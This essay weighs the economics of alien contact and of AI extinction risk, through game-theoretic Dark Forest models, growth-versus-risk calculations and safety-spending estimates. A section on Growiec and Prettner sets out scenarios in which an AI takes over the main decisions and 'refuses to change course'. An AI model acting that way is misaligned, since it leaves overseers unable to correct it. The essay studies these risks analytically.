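In the second game, the aliens already know about Earth and move first. If they strike, they get g and Earth gets −1. If they do nothing, Earth can either strike, which reverses those payoffs, or do nothing, which gives both sides 0. Earth would strike, leaving the aliens with −1, so the aliens strike first. They would do so even if they thought Earth might be peaceful, because g is greater than the 0 they would get from peace.

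This result comes from payoffs in which a strike uses up nothing, always works and never reveals who launched it, and in which contact with Earth is worth nothing to the aliens. Naudé mentions that a civilisation would be careful about striking in case it gave away its own position, but neither game includes that danger.

Suppose instead that destroying Earth is worth 1 to the aliens, that the attack costs them 0.2, and that there is a 10 percent chance of a retaliation that costs them 10. The strike is then worth

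1 − 0.2 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.2.

Doing nothing is worth 0 to the aliens, more than a strike, so they leave Earth alone and Earth can broadcast safely. If Earth faces the same odds in the second game, it does not strike either. The aliens would strike only if the chance of retaliation were below 8 percent, or below 5 percent if peaceful contact were worth 0.3 to them.

If the aliens want only safety, and being attacked would be a loss of 10 to them, the benefit of 1 means they see a 10 percent chance that Earth will attack them some day. Their chance of disaster is then 10 percent whether they wait or strike, and striking also brings a loss of 0.2. They should therefore strike only if doing so lowers their chance of disaster by more than 2 percentage points.

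The same reasoning exposes a weakness in the second game. Earth moves last, after the aliens have chosen peace, so it faces no further threat within the game. It attacks only because it gains g by doing so. If g were zero and an attack took any effort, Earth would not attack and the aliens would have no reason to strike first.

### Deterrence between stars

Researchers on deterrence study whether a first strike would make the striker safer. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, compares the Dark Forest to the early Cold War, when some American strategists wanted a preventive war. In 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a serious threat. The planners thought war was inevitable and would be worse if it came later, an example of the commitment problem faced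 by a power that expects to lose its lead.

The United States did not attack. Korhonen attributes this partly to moral and political objections and partly to fear of retaliation, because some Soviet warheads would have got through and the loss of even one city would have been a disaster. He thinks a civilisation considering an attack on Earth would face a similar problem, because it could never be sure of destroying everyone who might hit back.

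Light-speed delay makes the attacker's information old. If the aliens live 50 light years away and their weapons travel at half the speed of light, a signal that leaves Earth in 2026 reaches them in 2076, and the weapons arrive in 2176. By then people might have settlements elsewhere in the solar system that the attackers never saw. Korhonen points out that a suspicious civilisation also has to consider whether a friendly message is a trap set to draw out aggressors.

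He also argues that a civilisation strong enough to ignore retaliation would have little reason to attack. It could live in space, recycle its materials and mine asteroids, so one inhabited planet would add almost nothing to its wealth. If people could never threaten it, killing them would not make it safer. A civilisation that could send probes to other stars but still lived on one or a few planets would be more dangerous. A one-tonne object moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the energy of all the world's nuclear weapons. Such a civilisation might therefore fear any neighbour with spacecraft, even a friendly one that might have an accident.

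The aliens might expect Earth to become dangerous in a thousand years and know that it cannot retaliate now. Deterrence then depends on the strike being slow or incomplete, or on some other civilisation punishing the attacker. The Cold War comparison does not help much here, since the Soviet Union already had the bomb when Eisenhower heard the plan. A very old civilisation could also have stationed weapons near every promising planet long ago. Korhonen replies that such a civilisation would have struck before people developed any technology, so people's existence is some evidence against this possibility.

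Impatience would not make striking more attractive. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, a loss 50 years from now counts for only about 8 percent of its size. Discounting makes retaliation matter less, but it reduces the threat of an attack from Earth just as much if that attack is equally far off. In the example, an impatient civilisation would see little at stake either way, so it would not strike and would avoid losing the 0.2.

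A civilisation has more reason to fear others if its clocks run slowly, for example because its members live aboard vessels moving at nearly the speed of light. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers vessels on which less than an hour passes for every year in the rest of the galaxy. A rival could develop for a thousand years while less than six weeks passed on board. The paper finds that this gives such a civilisation a strong motive to hide, or to send out probes to destroy possible rivals early. It also describes how the vessels could defend themselves by steering unpredictably so that an attacker cannot aim.

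### Civilisations that nobody has observed

Naudé's games have two players, but a civilisation in a real galaxy could never be sure that nobody else was watching. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines sixteen treatments of the decision to strike and finds that ten assume a known set of players. The other six include unseen civilisations only in simulations, in informal arguments, or in games where attacks arrive instantly.

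In one of the paper's examples, a civilisation knows that its neighbour will start attacking it after the first period. The civilisation has a 90 percent chance of surviving any period in which nobody attacks. The neighbour's attack would destroy it 99 percent of the time, and its own strike would destroy the neighbour 90 percent of the time. Over three periods, it would be alive at the start of 2.63 on average if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, a gain of about 0.72 from striking.

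Now add a third civilisation that destroys the aggressor anyway, attacks anyone who struck first and protects anyone who did not. In the worst case, striking loses the first civilisation about 0.9 periods compared with doing nothing. If w is the chance that such a third party exists, striking is still the better bet only while

(1 − w) × 0.72 is at least w × 0.9,

which means that w can be at most about 44.5 percent. The longer the civilisation hopes to live, the more a third party can matter. Over 200 later periods the limit falls to about 4 percent.

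Dam proves that the limit is below one half for every choice, including doing nothing and cooperating, as long as the civilisation assumes nothing about the parties it cannot see. An unseen civilisation might attack those who strike or those who don't. The theorem therefore removes the certainty of the Dark Forest argument but does not show that peace is safer. It does not apply to a civilisation that knows every choice but one would destroy it.

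As Dam recounts, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argued in 2018 that two civilisations unable to communicate could end up in a war that neither wants. In 2024 Jebari and Asker argued that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many more exist and that something has kept them from attacking one another. If both civilisations reasoned this way, they could avoid the war.

### The drive to colonise

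Naudé's other reason for expecting a threat is that civilisations may want to expand, even if they do not fear Earth. Resources on any one planet are finite, so a growing civilisation eventually has to expand, and natural selection may favour those that do. Some may also think expansion is morally urgent. He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that each century of delay in colonising the local supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, loses about 10³⁸ potential human lives. Even a peaceful civilisation might expand to stop a hostile one from taking its neighbourhood. Any of these civilisations might want to take Earth before people spread beyond it.

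Large-scale colonisation fits awkwardly with the Dark Forest hypothesis, in which civilisations survive by staying hidden. A civilisation that fills a thousand star systems is easy to detect, and anyone who fears its expansion has a reason to attack it. Hiding can explain why we see no other civilisations only if most of them hide, and in that case few should be colonising.

Expansion might also be a poor investment. Naudé cites Hickman's calculation that making Mars habitable would take about 700 years, and that land sales there would have to bring in more than 10²⁴ dollars to repay the loans. At an interest rate of 3 percent, each dollar borrowed for 700 years grows to a debt of nearly a billion dollars. A civilisation would have to be extremely patient, or care about something other than profit, to pay for such projects.

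Naudé himself doubts that human motives are a good guide to superintelligences, which did not evolve as people did. They might cooperate with each other or stay out of each other's way. They might also explore the galaxy from home with instruments. He notes that people once had to sail to China for tea, but a civilisation that can make anything from local materials does not need to send ships.

### When expanding civilisations would meet

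Robin Hanson, who modelled the wages of people competing with machines, developed a theory with three colleagues to explain why no expanding civilisation has arrived yet (*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, 2021). He calls such civilisations "grabby" because they take over the space they reach, visibly change it and prevent new civilisations from arising there.

Humanity seems to have appeared suspiciously early in the universe's history, after only 13.8 billion years. Life may have to get through several very unlikely steps before it produces something like humanity, and estimates of their number range from 3 to 9. If there are n such steps, the chance that a planet has completed them all by time t grows roughly as tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce advanced life. Small, dim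 stars can shine for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear in the distant future.

Hanson's explanation is that there is a deadline. Grabby civilisations will eventually fill the universe, so no new ones can arise after that, and humanity's date is ordinary among those that arise in time. The model has three parameters, each fitted to a different piece of evidence:

| Parameter | Evidence |
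|---|---|
| Number of hard steps | The history of life on Earth |
| How often grabby civilisations appear | The date of humanity's own appearance, assumed to be typical |
| How fast they expand | The absence of any visible ones in the sky |

An empty sky is much less surprising if grabby civilisations expand at nearly the speed of light, because they would be visible only briefly before they arrived. If a civilisation a billion light years away started expanding at half the speed of light, then, ignoring the expansion of the universe, people would see it after a billion years and meet it a billion years later. At nine tenths of the speed of light, it would arrive only about 110 million years after its light.

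Hanson and his colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe and that humanity would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Naudé uses Hanson's earlier estimate of about 500 million years.

These estimates are fragile because they come from one planet's history. If planets around dim stars rarely stay habitable for long, humanity may not be early, and most of the reason for the model disappears. Naudé also reports the possibility that colonisation spreads unevenly and Earth lies in one of the large regions left empty.

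Hanson's model estimates when expanding, or "grabby", civilisations would meet, but not what each would gain or lose. Two such civilisations that met at a border might trade, fight or stop expanding. People would be in a very different position if they still lived on one planet when another civilisation's border reached them.

### Good, bad and indifferent contact

Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, describe a much wider range of outcomes than the games allow. People might learn only that extraterrestrials exist, which the researchers count as a modest benefit. They might receive advice on curing disease or avoiding a global catastrophe. They might also receive only dull television broadcasts and lose interest.

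Some harmful outcomes fall outside every model of strategic behaviour. Visitors could bring a disease or an invasive species, though their biology might be too different from life on Earth for either to spread. They could accidentally damage human computers with a message, or demoralise people by being so far ahead. A well-meaning civilisation could lose control of its own AI, which would then be dangerous to everyone else.

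Baum and colleagues also point out that unselfish aliens could be dangerous. A civilisation that valued all lives equally would replace humanity, even without any bias against humans, if it could use Earth's resources to support 80 billion of its own kind instead of 8 billion people. Others might destroy humanity to protect Earth's ecosystems, or to protect weaker civilisations from human expansion. Trade or deterrence might not work on such civilisations, since they may care little about their own losses.

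The researchers' main reason for optimism is that exponential growth may be impossible to sustain across a galaxy. Civilisations that tried it would have collapsed, and the survivors would have learned to use resources sustainably. But the researchers acknowledge that a sustainable civilisation could still be expanding as fast as its resources allow, and that such a civilisation would probably take Earth's resources.

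"Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?" gives no probabilities, so its longer list of harms does not mean that harm is more likely than benefit. The paper still recommends that early messages stick to mathematics and leave out human biology, which a hostile listener could use to design a weapon. It also recommends that people avoid looking like a fast-growing civilisation, partly by limiting greenhouse gases, since other civilisations could observe changes in the atmosphere from far away.

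Radio and television signals have been leaking into space for about a century, so anyone within 100 light years with good enough receivers may already have noticed Earth. Naudé's first game gives Earth the option of never being noticed, which it may no longer have.

### Trade between stars

If contact were peaceful, the two sides might trade goods. In *The Theory of Interstellar Trade* (1978), Paul Krugman considered how to calculate interest on cargo travelling at close to the speed of light, when less time passes on the ship than on the planets.

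Suppose two planets are 10 light years apart and at rest relative to each other, and a ship travels between them at 80 percent of the speed of light. The journey takes 12.5 years by the planets' clocks and 7.5 by the ship's. A merchant who spends 100 on cargo could have lent the money at 5 percent instead. After 12.5 years she would have 184, so the cargo must sell for at least that much. If she calculated the interest using the ship's clock, she might accept 144, which is less than she would have earned by lending. Krugman's first theorem is that the interest should be calculated using the planets' clocks.

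The second theorem is that competition makes interest rates equal on the two planets, even though shipping makes the prices of goods differ. A merchant who has sold her cargo on the far planet can buy goods and return at once, or first lend the money there for a year. If a year's lending paid more there than at home, merchants would stay to lend, which would push the rate down. If it paid less, they would bring their money home sooner, and the rate would rise.

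Krugman's theorems hold only if nobody steals, and they assume that someone will honour a contract decades after signing it, on a planet whose courts the merchant has never seen. A round trip in his example takes 25 years. At an annual discount factor of 0.95, a payment that far away is worth about 28 percent of its face value, so future trade gives an impatient party little reason to keep its word. Information would be easier to trade than goods, since a radio message costs far less to send than a ship and arrives sooner. But a message cannot be returned if it disappoints the buyer, or taken back if the buyer does not pay.

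### How markets might react

Some forecasts concern the first days after people learned of aliens, long before any trade. In a 2021 Bloomberg column, which appears in The Business Standard as *If the Pentagon takes UFOs seriously, so should markets*, Tyler Cowen supposed that the US government released its secret files on UFOs and that several senators said they could not rule out an alien origin. He predicted that most prices would hardly move. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing, might rise briefly. Defence shares would rise, and so would the dollar, because the US government seems to know the most about UFOs.

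In Marginal Revolution's *How would actual alien spacecraft influence asset prices?*, Cowen argues that visitors who only watch do not change how many iPhones people buy. Many Americans believed in alien spacecraft after the Second World War, and this does not seem to have moved markets. The aliens might one day destroy everyone, but gold and Bitcoin would not help then. In theory, though, a higher risk of extinction should raise interest rates. Cowen insisted that he meant every word of the post literally.

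According to The Independent's *Bank of England must plan for a financial crisis triggered by aliens*, Helen McCaw, a former senior analyst at the Bank, wrote to its governor, Andrew Bailey, in January 2026. She urged him to prepare for the day the US government confirms that aliens exist, and warned of extreme price swings and bank collapses. Investors might rush into gold, or they might sell it if they thought new spacecraft would soon bring back precious metals from space.

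According to Disruption Banking, McCaw had already set out the policy questions in a 2024 white paper for the Sol Foundation, a group that studies the consequences of UFO disclosure. The paper argues that economists are badly prepared because their models work with known odds, as in roulette, and nobody could attach odds to the confirmation of aliens. It also describes how panic can cross borders. When Ireland guaranteed deposits at six financial institutions in September 2008, customers withdrew money from banks in Britain and elsewhere to get the same protection. Governments that learned about aliens at different times might set off similar movements of money. McCaw told Freetrade's *Unknown unknowns* that the most useful step would be to brief central bankers in advance, so that they would not be dealing with their own shock during a crisis.

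The two forecasts are compatible because Cowen's is about a senators' press conference and McCaw's is about official confirmation. If confirmation would cut share prices by 30 percent, and the press conference raises the probability of confirmation from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, prices should fall by only about 0.06 percent.

The US government has since done something close to what Cowen imagined. *Trump releases dozens of govt files on alleged UFO sightings* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the Defence Department published about 160 files in May 2026 and that experts found no conclusive evidence of alien life in them. *New UFO files show Pentagon contractor planned underground vault for "exotic material"* (CBS News, 2026) covers a later batch published in November. These releases don't test McCaw's warning, because it is about proof of alien life.

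The white paper is less careful about that distinction. It treats unexplained objects as physical craft with abilities beyond known engineering, whereas the investigator Mick West told reporters that the new videos show small white dots a long way off. A central bank can plan for a panic without accepting the paper's premise, because people could panic over a false announcement and many of the preparations would be useful in any sudden loss of confidence.

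### Should people speed up AI because of aliens?

Naudé concludes that people should develop AI faster as a precaution, because they may need it to detect alien civilisations and defend themselves. He also wants high economic growth to pay for it, and more research into why no one has detected alien civilisations. He argues that without advanced AI, an alien superintelligence may eventually wipe people out if nothing else does first, and that advanced AI would give them at least a small chance of survival.

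Naudé's own figures give little reason to hurry. If the first grabby civilisation is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next billion years, the average wait is 500 million years and the chance that it arrives in any particular century is one in ten million. Spending a century on making AI safer would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of an existential catastrophe by more than that. Naudé writes that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human values, which suggests that the possible reduction is far larger.

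A hidden civilisation of the Dark Forest kind could strike sooner. But if it is millions of years ahead, as he expects, reaching superintelligence a century earlier would not close the gap. That century would matter only against a rival at nearly the same stage. If civilisations reach that stage at random times over a billion years, the chance that a given one does so within a thousand years of humanity is about two in a million.

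Faster progress in AI could even provoke an attack. In the earlier example, the aliens estimated a 10 percent chance that Earth would attack them some day and a 10 percent chance that it would retaliate if they struck. If human progress raised the chance of an attack by Earth to 15 percent and left the chance of retaliation unchanged, striking would be worth 1.5 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.3, and the aliens would strike. Progress makes Earth safer only if it adds enough to the aliens' fear of retaliation. Naudé approvingly quotes Baum and colleagues' advice to avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilisation, which is hard to reconcile with his call for fast growth and expansion into the galaxy.

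The argument also undermines itself. Naudé predicts that alien civilisations will be machines because he thinks self-improving AI tends to take over wherever it appears. If that is right, AI on Earth is the nearer danger, and speeding up its development brings that danger forward. Three months earlier, he had classed a catastrophe from human-made AI as science fiction. If it is, so is the alien superintelligence, because he infers its existence from the same expected course of development.

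He also mentions that superintelligence may destroy nearly every civilisation that reaches humanity's present level, which would strengthen the case against haste. The number of civilisations that colonise galaxies equals the number of suitable planets, multiplied by the chance that such a planet produces a civilisation at humanity's present level, and by the chance that such a civilisation goes on to colonise. Since nobody sees any, at least one of the two chances must be tiny. If the second is tiny, nearly every civilisation at humanity's stage fails, possibly because superintelligence destroys it. Finding even fossil microbes on Mars would make it more likely that the second chance is tiny, because it would suggest that life starts easily.

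If hostile civilisations exist and will eventually arrive, a humanity that never built advanced technology would have no defence against them. This is a reason not to give up advanced AI for ever, but it is compatible with taking centuries to build it.

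## Weighing growth against extinction

Taking centuries to build advanced AI would also have a downside, because everyone alive in the meantime would go without the wealth and medicine it might bring. Several economists have weighed that loss against the danger. Thompson tries to explain why a superintelligence would harm people, but these economists take the probability of extinction as given and ask how high it can be before building advanced AI stops being worth the risk.

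Models that weigh growth against extinction put wealth and survival into the same units. US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times the $40,000 the average person consumes a year. At that rate, people would give up about 6 percent of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing that year of life.

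Let today's life have a utility of 6 and extinction a utility of 0, and let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. The value of a rise in c depends on risk aversion, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At a risk aversion of 1, utility is 6 + ln c, and doubling a person's consumption halves the value of one more dollar. At a risk aversion of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, and doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter.

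Suppose a superintelligence would raise everyone's consumption tenfold if it didn't kill them. With logarithmic utility, each person's utility would rise from 6 to 8.3, so the highest acceptable risk of extinction would be 1 − 6/8.3, or 28 percent. With a risk aversion of 2, utility would rise only to 6.9, and the highest acceptable risk would be 13 percent. At that level of risk aversion, the acceptable risk can never exceed 14.3 percent, because utility stays below 7 however rich people become.

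| Rise in consumption | Risk accepted, logarithmic utility | Risk aversion 1.5 | Risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 10 times | 28% | 19% | 13% |
| 1,000 times | 54% | 24% | 14.3% |
| Without limit | 100% | 25% | 14.3% |

The ceiling also depends on the value of life. With a risk aversion of 2, it falls to about 8 percent if a year of life is worth 12 years' consumption, and rises to 25 percent if a year of life is worth 3 years' consumption. The figures in the table also apply only if everyone's consumption grows equally. If half of the people gained nothing, as workers without capital might under full automation, while the other half's consumption rose tenfold, average utility would be 6.45 and the acceptable risk would fall from 13 to 7 percent.

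### How long to run a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long people should let a dangerous AI run. In his simplest model, each year of running it raises consumption by 10 percent and brings a 1 percent chance of extinction, a risk figure Jones says he made up. Another year is worthwhile as long as the growth exceeds the risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. That value is 6 today, so the growth of 10 percent exceeds the weighted risk of 6 percent, and people should start. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and they should stop once a year of it is worth 10 years' consumption.

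With logarithmic utility, people stop taking the risk only after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the loss is 12 percent a year and the gain is only 10 percent, so they should never start, whatever their risk aversion.

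Rich and poor people would disagree about how much extinction risk to accept for faster growth, as Jones points out, so the acceptable risk depends on whose preferences count. At a risk aversion of 2, a person with half the average consumption values a year of life at 2.5 times her annual consumption and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent in return for 10 percent growth. A person with twice the average consumption values a year of life at 13 times his and would accept no more than about 0.8 percent.

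In Jones's richer model, people face a single risk of extinction when they adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk at which adopting the AI is still worthwhile.

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
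| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2, even unlimited wealth justifies an extinction risk of only 7.1 percent. This is half of the 14.3 percent ceiling because, in this example, ordinary growth without AI would deliver half of the possible gain.

### If AI lengthens lives

The figures in the last column of the table are much higher because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, do not lose value as people get more of them. In Jones's model, people discount future years by 2 percent a year, 1 point for impatience and 1 point for the chance of dying. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5 percent, which makes a constant stream of good years worth a third more. People would accept up to a 25 percent risk of extinction for that gain, even with no extra consumption.

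Longer lives also weaken the case for waiting. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay an AI until it is safer, but his models don't include that option. Suppose the risk today is 4 percent, risk aversion is 2 and the AI would bring only faster growth. Applying his richer model to these figures shows that a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk below about 2.9 percent. If the AI would also halve the death rate, a ten-year delay isn't worthwhile even if it eliminates the risk.

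The model favors going ahead without a ten-year delay because it adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live and holds the birth rate constant. Ten more years at the higher death rate would leave the population permanently about 5 percent smaller. In the model, that loss is as bad as a 5 percent chance of extinction, which is larger than the 4 percent risk that the delay removes. Someone who considers extinction far worse than a slightly smaller population would choose to wait.

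Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If people hardly discount the future, and AI brings unlimited consumption but no extra years, the acceptable risk at a risk aversion of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. Jones replies to the worry about population growth with a simpler example, in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the number alive at any time, and someone who judges outcomes by total welfare would accept a 50 percent risk of extinction for it. This assumes that only the dangerous AI can lengthen lives. If safer tools could do the same a few decades later, most of the benefit would disappear.

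Jones also notes that his models treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people would regard extinction as far worse and would accept less risk than any of his figures.

### How much to spend on safety

If people build the AI anyway, they can still pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from Covid-19, which killed roughly 0.3 percent of the people it infected. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output to limit the deaths, mostly by staying at home. Jones thinks many experts would put the risk of an AI catastrophe in the next decade at 0.3 percent or higher. He does not claim that Americans gave up the right amount.

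If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year. This counts only people alive today, not future generations. Spread over ten years, that value would justify spending up to about 12 percent of output a year if the money removed the whole risk.

Spending probably could not eliminate the risk of extinction. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1 percent and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of the risk. He finds that people should spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. Counting the welfare of one future generation raises that spending to 29.5 percent. He also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from ranges he thought reasonable.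 The best choice averaged 8.1 percent of output a year, but in a third of the runs it was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

These shares look too high even on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8 percent of output for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 draft seems to count the consumption people give up over ten years as one year's worth. With that corrected, the best choice in the baseline is to spend nothing.

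The case for spending more can still hold after the correction, depending on how much the money achieves. One percent of a year's output is $850 per person, which is worth paying if it lowers the risk of death by 0.0085 percentage points, or about one in 12,000. In Jones's baseline, the first 1 percent of output lowers the risk by only 0.0035 points, so the spending would need to be about two and a half times as effective. That is quite possible because people have spent so little. Worldwide spending on preventing an AI catastrophe was, by one estimate, about $50 million in 2020, whereas 1 percent of US output is nearly $300 billion.

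A government might still refuse to pay. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh gave two reasons why markets and governments are likely to spend too little on preventing extinction. The benefits go largely to future generations, who cannot pay or vote, and every country gets them whether or not it contributes, so each would prefer that others pay.

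### Four steps to extinction

Jones does not explain where his probabilities of extinction come from. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the probability down into four steps. They write about "transformative AI", which can do every economically valuable task better than people can.

The steps are that such an AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions (p₂), that its goals are misaligned at that point (p₃), and, if they are not, that nobody can correct them when they later turn out to be wrong (p₄). A takeover need not involve force, since competition could bring about a gradual disempowerment. The total probability of catastrophe is

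p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄.

If every step has a probability of one half, the total is 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19 percent. If the AI is certain to arrive, 80 percent likely to take over, and 10 percent likely to fail at each of the last two steps, the total is about 15 percent. These totals are similar, but the chance of a takeover that goes well is 6 percent in the first case and 65 percent in the second.

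Growiec and Prettner chose such sets of numbers to match totals that well-known people have given, which range from less than 0.01 percent to more than 95 percent. The numbers are illustrations, and the two economists warn readers not to attribute them to these people, since nobody had asked them about the individual steps.

They describe five ways in which a takeover could end in catastrophe:

- The AI wants something unrelated to people, as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser does.
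- Its goal covers only part of what people need. It might provide food and entertainment but let the fresh water run out.
- Its goal includes something deadly, such as a new drug that makes people blissful and then kills them.
- Its goal is good at first, but rapid growth has side effects that build up, and the AI refuses to change course.
- It stops working, after people have come to depend on machines that only it can run.

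The side effects in the fourth case raise the extinction hazard, the probability per year that humanity dies out, given that it has survived so far. Suppose the hazard rises by 0.1 percentage points every time consumption grows by a factor of about 2.7. If consumption starts from subsistence and grows by 2 percent a year, humanity lasts 280 years on average. At 30 percent a year, humanity lasts 72 years on average.

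### Why the tolerated risk is so low

Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a planner who cares about everyone should accept in return for 30 percent growth instead of 1.75 percent. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner should accept an immediate risk of at most 0.28 percent. If extinction is certain to come eventually, the planner should build the AI only if extinction is at least 196 years away. If the hazard rises steadily with consumption, the planner should never build it. With logarithmic utility, the acceptable immediate risk is 45 percent.

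The acceptable risk of 0.28 percent is far below the figures in Jones's models, and much of the difference comes from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, below which people die. Their results match a world in which today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, as if a person could live on one dollar a year. With a risk aversion of 1.5, people in that world would value a year of life at more than 400 years' consumption. Using Jones's value of six years' consumption instead, with everything else unchanged, raises the acceptable risk to about 16 percent. The 0.28 percent figure is therefore much weaker evidence against building the AI than it appears.

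They also calculate what people would pay for complete safety, using logarithmic utility, under which people accept more risk. To avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year for ever. They would give up so much because consumption is assumed to grow 30 percent a year, which would bring them back to today's level in about seven years. This share is less sensitive to the value of life than the tolerated risk is. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, people would still give up about 80 percent.

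These payments can't be compared with Jones's spending shares, because they would buy complete safety, which nobody knows how to provide. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They cite a 2022 estimate that only about 400 people worldwide worked on aligning AI, and note that the number has surely grown since. But a high willingness to pay shows only that safety would be valuable if someone could supply it.

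### When faster growth lowers the risk

Jones and the two economists compare a dangerous future with a safe present. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that the present is not safe. They start from the dangers of existing technology, such as nuclear weapons.

Suppose humanity faces a 0.2 percent chance of extinction each year until it develops technology that removes the danger. If that takes 100 years, the total chance of extinction is about 18 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, it takes 50 years and the chance is about 10 percent. If technology stops advancing, the danger never ends, and the chance of extinction is 86 percent after 1,000 years and keeps rising towards certainty. Faster progress lowers the total risk even if the annual risk rises before it falls, because it also shortens the most dangerous period.

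Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the risk of extinction could eventually fall, because richer people are willing to sacrifice more for safety. In their model, a planner chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. At first the planner gives up nothing, because everyone is poor and extra consumption is valuable, so the risk rises with technology. Later, an extra dollar matters less and there is more to lose, so the planner starts to give up consumption and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar pattern for pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the change a "pivot to safety" and judges it consistent with the data on how societies behave as they get richer.

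The result again depends on risk aversion. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if risk aversion is above 1. Otherwise extra consumption stays so valuable that the planner never gives up enough of it, and extinction is eventually certain. The model also assumes that people can always lower the hazard by spending all the gains from new technology on safety. If they could not, they could survive only if consumption collapsed.

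In their main example, technology improves by 2 percent a year, risk aversion is 1.5, and the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and peaks in about 25 years. In the long run, consumption grows by 0.8 percent a year, because people spend most of the gains from technology on safety, and the hazard falls by 0.4 percent a year. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. If technology jumped ten years ahead, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten years of danger.

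The gain is small compared with the risks discussed in the debate about AI. If the leap ahead came from an AI that itself had a 2 percent chance of causing extinction, humanity's chance of survival would fall from 65 to about 64 percent.

### When it does not

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result covers progress that speeds up every technology equally. If only dangerous technology speeds up, faster growth can be fatal. In one of their examples, the hazard at time t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where the divisor represents safety measures that improve at their own pace. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the hazard adds up to 2 over all time, and humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving. If technology grows like (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the total is infinite and humanity is certain to die out.

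The result can also fail if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than having it. Suppose humanity will run ten experiments, each with a 1 percent chance of ending the world. The total risk is about 10 percent whether they take ten years or twenty. Jones's models work this way. But if hurrying makes each experiment more dangerous, faster progress raises the total risk. For example, if doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard, the experiments take half as long but the total risk rises to about 18 percent. Stopping would be safest, because people would never run the remaining experiments.

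Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress can still lower the risk if people already spend on safety and spend more in response to the greater danger. But they assume that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once, which is true of testing sewage for new diseases but not of protective equipment that every laboratory needs.

A later version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. That rate depends on how dangerous existing technology is compared with new experiments. Suppose that at today's speed of growth, the hazards of existing technology will add up to 0.2 and those of new experiments to 0.05. Doubling the speed halves the first and doubles the second, so the total falls from 0.25 to 0.2. Quadrupling the speed brings it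 back to 0.25. If the hazards of experiments instead add up to 0.8 at today's speed, the safest speed is half of today's.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, read the new version as an argument against slowing down and told executives that risk "is outrun". That goes too far, because the example rules out stopping for ever but allows for slowing down, such as pausing for a few years.

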